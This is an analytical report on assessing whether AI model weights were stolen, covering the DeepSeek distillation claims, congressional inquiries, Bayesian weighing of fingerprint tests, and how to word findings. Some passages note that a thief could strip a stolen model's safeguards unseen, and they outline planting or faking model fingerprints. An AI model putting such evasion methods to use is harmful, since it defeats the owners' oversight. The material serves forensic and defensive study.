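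People also overestimated how fully R1 had caught up. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing* notes that R1 appeared four months after o1-preview, OpenAI's first public reasoning model, but did not fully match the closed models. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up* that no one used R1 for economically valuable work. DeepSeek already had a track record when R1 appeared, having released its V2 models in the spring and summer of 2024.

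In April 2025 a House committee said that DeepSeek staff had infiltrated American models and broken their owners' terms of service, according to The Washington Times (2025). China's embassy called this groundless. When OpenAI and Anthropic accused DeepSeek in February 2026, they alleged distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, rather than the break-in that "infiltrated" may suggest. They may have been right, but the reported cost of DeepSeek's V3 model was poor evidence of distillation, because ordinary progress could explain that cost.

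### Why silence proves little

A thief doesn't have to release a stolen model to benefit from it. Anthropic can monitor people who use Claude through its service and ban their accounts. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains that this is harder with open-weight models, because users can run them on their own hardware. The same would be true of stolen weights. A thief could also remove the model's safeguards without the owner knowing.

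An adversary using a stolen model privately may not need a conspicuous data centre. If one server running the model produced 2,000 tokens a second across many tasks, it would generate about 130 million words a day, which is plenty for many intelligence tasks. If a laboratory used the model to speed up work on its own next model, outsiders would see only an ordinary improvement.

How much silence should lower suspicion depends on who the suspect is. If an intelligence service with stolen weights has a 10 per cent chance of revealing them within two years, two years of silence has a likelihood ratio of 0.90 and lowers a 20 per cent suspicion to about 18 per cent. If a company that needed sales had a 70 per cent chance of releasing something recognisable in that time, the ratio would be 0.30 and the suspicion would fall to about 7 per cent.

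### Representative Khanna's letters

The victims may know more than outsiders can infer. On 30 September 2026 Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Alper reports in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA* that Khanna asked for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to gain illegal access to their model weights, and asked how they protect those weights. Alper notes that few cases of malicious actors stealing model weights are known.

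In April, the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026) had already published letters asking nine AI companies whether they could stop Chinese actors from stealing their models and whether they had policies for telling the government about threats. Khanna's request for known theft attempts is more useful for establishing what happened, because a company can describe its defences without disclosing any incidents.

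The companies did not immediately respond to Alper's questions. Since then, none appears to have published a reply to Khanna or confirmed any theft of its weights. On 20 November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a report that attributes much of China's apparent progress to "capabilities extracted from American models". None of the report's five main findings alleges that weights were stolen, but the report also has a classified annex.

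If a company tells Khanna that it knows of no attempts to steal its weights, the denial is meaningful only if the company would have noticed a copy being taken. A company that records every transfer of its weights and has outsiders check the records can give such a denial. A list of failed attempts would also be useful, because it would show which models intruders were after and when, and investigators could compare those dates with rivals' later releases.

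## Combining the signs and stating a finding

Similar capability and odd behaviour are weak evidence of theft, while a test on the weights can be strong evidence. An analyst with several of these signs needs to combine them into one probability, allow for the chance that somebody faked part of the evidence, and word the finding so that readers don't overestimate its strength.

### A worked example

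Suppose a developer suspects that a rival stole its model's weights and used them in a product. All the numbers in this example are invented. Before comparing the models, the developer's investigators put the probability at 5 per cent, judging by what intruders could have reached and how much the rival wanted it. They then work with odds, the probability that the suspicion is true divided by the probability that it is false:

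1. The starting odds are 0.05 ÷ 0.95, or 0.053.
2. The rival's model is about as capable as the victim's, which is twice as likely if the rival stole the weights. The odds rise to 0.053 × 2, or 0.105.
3. The two models share some quirks, with a likelihood ratio of 1.5. The odds rise to 0.158.
4. The probability is the odds divided by one plus the odds: 0.158 ÷ 1.158, or about 14 per cent.

The investigators then obtain the rival's weights and run a test that detects 90 per cent of copies and wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 independent models. A positive result has a ratio of 0.90 ÷ 0.001, or 900, which raises the probability to about 99 per cent. A negative result has a ratio of 0.10 ÷ 0.999, or about 0.1, which lowers it to 1.6 per cent. Nearly all of the increase after a positive result comes from the weight test, since the probability would have reached about 98 per cent without the first two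 signs.

In the next table, the positive results are based on a test that detects 90 per cent of copies, and the negative results are based on a test that gives 1 false alarm in 1,000.

| Starting probability | After the two weak signs | Positive, 1 false alarm in 1,000 | Positive, 1 false alarm in 100 | Negative, test detects 90% | Negative, test detects 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 73% | 21% | 0.03% | 0.15% |
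| 1% | 2.9% | 96% | 73% | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| 5% | 14% | 99% | 93% | 1.6% | 7% |
| 20% | 43% | 99.9% | 99% | 7% | 27% |

The false-alarm rate matters most when there was little prior reason for suspicion, but it is hard to establish. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is no higher than 1 in 1,000, using control pairs alone, investigators would need about 3,000 unrelated pairs with no false alarms. The exact p-value from shuffling hidden units avoids the need for so many pairs.

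Even a perfect test for derivation can't distinguish a thief from a company that built on weights someone else leaked. If there is a 5 per cent chance that a rival that stole nothing built on leaked weights, the probability of a positive result without theft is 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.001, or about 0.046. The likelihood ratio falls from 900 to about 20, and the final probability of theft falls from 99 to 76 per cent.

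### Signs that share a cause

Multiplying ratios is correct only if each one accounts for the signs already counted. The 1.5 for shared quirks must therefore be the ratio among rivals that already match the victim's capability. If distillation tends to produce both signs together, an analyst who measures each ratio separately and multiplies them will count the same evidence twice.

The error grows with the number of signs. Suppose an analyst finds that a rival's model has the victim's style, its mistakes and its way of laying out an answer. Each has a 90 per cent chance of appearing in a stolen or distilled model and a 10 per cent chance in any other. If 30 per cent of rivals that stole nothing distilled the victim's model, each sign is about 2.65 times as likely after a theft as without one (0.90 ÷ 0.34). Multiplying the three ratios gives about 19, which would raise a 5 per cent suspicion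 to 49 per cent.

The correct calculation compares the chances of seeing all three signs together:

- With theft: 0.9³ = 0.729
- Without theft: 0.3 × 0.9³ + 0.7 × 0.1³ = 0.219

The ratio is 3.3, and the probability of theft is only 15 per cent. Adding more signs of this kind can't raise the ratio above 1 ÷ 0.3, because they are all as likely after distillation as after theft.

Something similar may have happened with Nvidia's Nemotron models. *Models don't have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026) searched two catalogues for the models that most resembled them. Ten Nemotron models that Nvidia had built on its own base weights still behaved rather like Alibaba's Qwen models, which made up 20.4 per cent of their closest neighbours but only 14.9 per cent of the catalogue. When the paper compared weights instead, using a smaller catalogue, Qwen models made up 11.9 per cent of the closest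 neighbours, almost exactly what chance would give.

Nvidia has said it used Qwen models to produce training data, which could explain why the models behaved similarly even though their weights weren't similar. Chang and colleagues didn't test that explanation, and some of them work for the companies that make the two comparison tools. Still, anyone who counted these models' behavioural similarities as separate signs of copied weights would have been badly misled.

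### Matches chosen after the comparison

An analyst who picks out features after seeing which ones match leaves out the evidence against copying. Suppose a copy shares each of 20 independent quirks with the original 40 per cent of the time, and an unrelated model shares each one 10 per cent of the time. Each match then has a likelihood ratio of 4 for copying, and each mismatch has a ratio of 0.60 ÷ 0.90, or 0.67. If the rival's model matches on three quirks, those three alone give a ratio of 64 for copying, but all 20 together give about 0.065, or roughly 15 to 1 against it.

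If the analyst reports only the three matches, the combined ratio is 4³, or 64, and the probability of copying rises from 5 to 77 per cent. Including the 17 mismatches lowers the ratio to 64 × 0.67¹⁷, or about 0.065, and the probability to 0.3 per cent. A copy would have matched on about eight of the 20 quirks and an unrelated model on about two, so three matches are evidence against copying.

### Screening many models

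A developer might test every new model on the market rather than only one it suspects. With 200 independent comparisons and a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or 18 per cent.

Each model is also much less likely to be a stolen copy at the outset. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that exactly one of the 200 is a stolen copy, and the developer has no idea which. If a single model tests positive, the probability that it is the stolen one is about 19 per cent, compared with 99 per cent after the same result on a rival that was already under suspicion.

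Qiu and colleagues found that false alarms accumulated when they compared each suspect with 50 candidate ancestors. REEF, an older method that examines models' internal signals, apparently cleared only about a tenth of the innocent models. The paper labels this figure "recall", which normally means the share of guilty models caught, but its explanation describes false alarms. A false-alarm rate of about 4.5 per cent per comparison would be enough to leave only a tenth of innocent models cleared.

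One remedy is a stricter threshold. To keep the chance of any false alarm among 200 models at 1 in 1,000, the developer needs a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 200,000 per model. It can also run a second test that relies on different evidence. Repeating the first test helps less, because whatever caused the false alarm, such as shared training data, will still be present.

### Faked and planted resemblances

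A rival that hides a copy makes a negative result less informative, as the last column of the table shows, and a planted resemblance does the same to a positive result. Someone who obtained a developer's secret list of prompts and responses could train an unrelated model to give those responses, either to discredit that model's maker or to waste the developer's time. If the chance of such a plant is 1 in 1,000, the ratio for a match can't exceed 1,000, even if coincidence would produce a match only once in a million.

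A company that sells access to a model could also imitate a better model's fingerprint so that customers think they are getting that model. *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (2026) is about this risk. Investigators who can see the weights are harder to fool this way than those who can only send queries.

The accuser may cheat as well. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, made false evidence against image-recognition models that nobody had stolen:

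1. The accuser trains a model of its own.
2. It alters some images very slightly so that its model labels them wrongly. Images like these often fool other models in the same way.
3. It registers the images and the wrong labels as its fingerprint, with a date.
4. When a competitor later releases an independent model, the accuser shows that this model makes the same mistakes.

The trick worked against every scheme that Liu and colleagues tried and on Amazon's commercial Rekognition service, but they have not shown that it works on language models. *FIT-Print* (2025) describes the same attack and notes that a date stamp doesn't prevent it, since the accuser registers the fingerprint before the competitor's model exists. Depositing a secret list with a third party is still useful, but the third party should also try the list on independent models that the accuser has never seen. Xiong and colleagues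 go further and have the judge assign the questions and responses.

### The Farewell operation

Victims can plant flaws in what they expect a thief to take. In 1981 Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB officer whom French intelligence called Farewell, supplied about 4,000 documents on Soviet collection of Western technology, including what amounted to a list of the items the Soviets wanted. Weiss (1996), in *Duping the Soviets*, recalls proposing to CIA director William Casey in January 1982 that the United States supply altered versions of those items that would seem genuine but fail later.

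According to Weiss, faulty computer chips went into Soviet military equipment, defective plans disrupted chemical plants and a tractor factory, and the Pentagon passed on misleading information about stealth aircraft. He worked on the policy, and some of the claims about the operation are doubtful.

| Claim | Source | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| The CIA fed altered products to Soviet collectors | Weiss | Generally accepted, though largely on participants' word |
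| Flawed turbines went into a gas pipeline | Weiss | Rests on his account |
| Sabotaged software blew up the pipeline | Thomas Reed, a former White House official | Disputed |
| The Soviet space shuttle was a design NASA had rejected | Weiss | Doubtful |
| The Soviets never detected the operation | Weiss | Disputed |

The explosion is the most famous part of the story. In a book that the Taipei Times (2004) previewed, Reed wrote that the KGB had stolen pipeline software from a Canadian company after the Americans had tampered with it. Weiss had mentioned turbines but neither software nor an explosion. In *Farewell Dossier*, Oleson (2024) tells Reed's version but adds that the scholar Thomas Rid found no press reports from 1982 to confirm it, and that a former KGB official denies it. Accounts of the explosion's date range from April to the end of October 1982. Casey heard about the plan in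 January, and Reed said the software ran normally for four or five months before the explosion, so April is too early.

Buran, the Soviet shuttle, closely resembled the American orbiter that flew, which is hard to explain if it was a rejected design. Oleson writes that Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow, warned that the Americans might be feeding the Soviets shuttle data. Oleson also quotes an account that the Soviets eventually realised some of what they had stolen was bogus and could no longer trust the rest.

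A planted flaw in the rival's product shows that the rival used the planted file, but not which genuine files it took. Casey told very few people about the operation. An American analyst who didn't know about it might have found a doctored chip in a Soviet radar and reported a successful theft that helped the Soviet Union, when the chip was meant to harm it.

### Putting the result into words

"Likely" can mean 55 per cent to one reader and 90 per cent to another. American intelligence analysts therefore follow *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence that ties each term for likelihood to a percentage range. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) sets out a similar scale.

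| American term | Range | British term | Approximate range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely | 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95–100% |

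On the American scale, the 14 per cent in the worked example is "very unlikely". A reader given only that label might drop the matter, so the analyst should also report that the estimate nearly tripled. The British scale leaves gaps between its bands. An estimate of 22 per cent falls in one of these gaps, so the analyst has to choose between the bands on either side.

Confidence, unlike likelihood, describes how sound the basis for the estimate is. British analysts rate it high, moderate or low after considering their information, the rigour of their analysis and how quickly the situation is changing. ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence because readers confuse them.

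Separating the sentences hasn't ended the confusion. In a 2019 paper, the National Intelligence University (2024), which trains American intelligence officers, complained that agencies defined confidence differently and seemed to choose "moderate" by default. It gave "almost certainly" followed by "low confidence" as an example of a nonsensical finding. The safest course is to state the reason for each confidence rating right after it.

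A theft finding needs this treatment three times, because the answers on taking, content and benefit can differ a great deal, as they did in the W-88 damage assessment. For the version of the worked example in which a leak is possible, a finding might read:

- Taking: The rival likely stole the weights. Confidence in this judgement is moderate, because a leaked copy would produce the same match and the estimate of how often that happens is rough.
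- Content: The rival almost certainly had the complete weights of the March version. Confidence is high, because every layer matches and the control pairs gave the expected results. There is no evidence on whether it also had the training data.
- Benefit: The rival likely released a comparable model 6 to 18 months earlier than it otherwise would have. Confidence is low, because the later date rests on the opinions of three engineers.

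The analyst should also state what would change the finding, such as proof that a licensed customer had leaked the March version. Governments seldom give this much detail in public. *Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations*, a study by the German think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, found that the states it examined only occasionally mentioned technical evidence when blaming someone for a cyber operation, and gave a level of confidence or likelihood in only a few cases.

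### Answering an accusation

An accused company can do more than deny the claim. It can:

- give an outside examiner dated checkpoints and training logs, as Upstage offered its records in the Solar dispute
- let the examiner run a weight test in private, so that the weights stay secret
- produce the licence or download record for any model it started from
- ask to see the accuser's evidence tried on models known to be independent

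Suppose 40 per cent of innocent companies would open complete records to an examiner and 5 per cent of thieves could produce a set that passed. Convincing records would have a ratio of 0.05 ÷ 0.40, or 0.125, and would lower the 14 per cent suspicion to 2 per cent. A refusal would have a ratio of 0.95 ÷ 0.60, or about 1.6, and would raise it only to 20 per cent. Innocent companies also have trade secrets to protect, so investigators shouldn't treat a refusal as proof of theft. A government accused of copying a warhead has even more reason to keep its records secret.

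Qiu and colleagues propose a "non-infringement score", which is the p-value from testing whether any model on a list of possible ancestors is unusually close to the accused model. The score averaged above 0.85 for models with no ancestor on the list and was close to zero for those that had one. An exact p-value would average about 0.5 for innocent models, and the score covers only the models on the list, so a score of 0.85 doesn't mean an 85 per cent chance of innocence.

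The burden of proof shouldn't fall on the accused alone. Before calling one model the parent of another, Chang and colleagues require official documentation, verified checkpoints or an authoritative outside analysis, and they don't accept similarity by itself. Zhang and colleagues point out that a false positive could do legal and reputational damage.

### The cost of each mistake

A wrongly accused company can lose customers or a government contract, and a wrongly accused person can lose a career, as Wen Ho Lee did at Los Alamos. The accuser loses credibility, may have revealed its secret fingerprints, and may stop looking for the real leak. If a victim misses a theft, the thief keeps the copy, the hole in the victim's security stays open, and honest competitors have to compete with a stolen product.

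Liu and colleagues describe the same trade-off for a judge choosing the score that counts as a match. If the judge uses the highest score among independent models, few thieves escape but false claims are easy. Using the lowest score among known copies makes false claims hard, but a thief can then escape by changing a stolen model only a little.

The probability at which it makes sense to act depends on the two costs:

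Threshold = cost of acting wrongly ÷ (cost of acting wrongly + cost of missing a theft)

If a false public accusation would do nine times as much harm as a missed theft, the developer should be at least 90 per cent sure before it accuses anyone. An unnecessary check of its own access logs might do only a tenth as much harm as a missed theft, so the developer should check them if the probability of theft is above about 9 per cent. At 14 per cent, the developer in the example should go through its logs and ask for the rival's records, but it should not name the rival in public.
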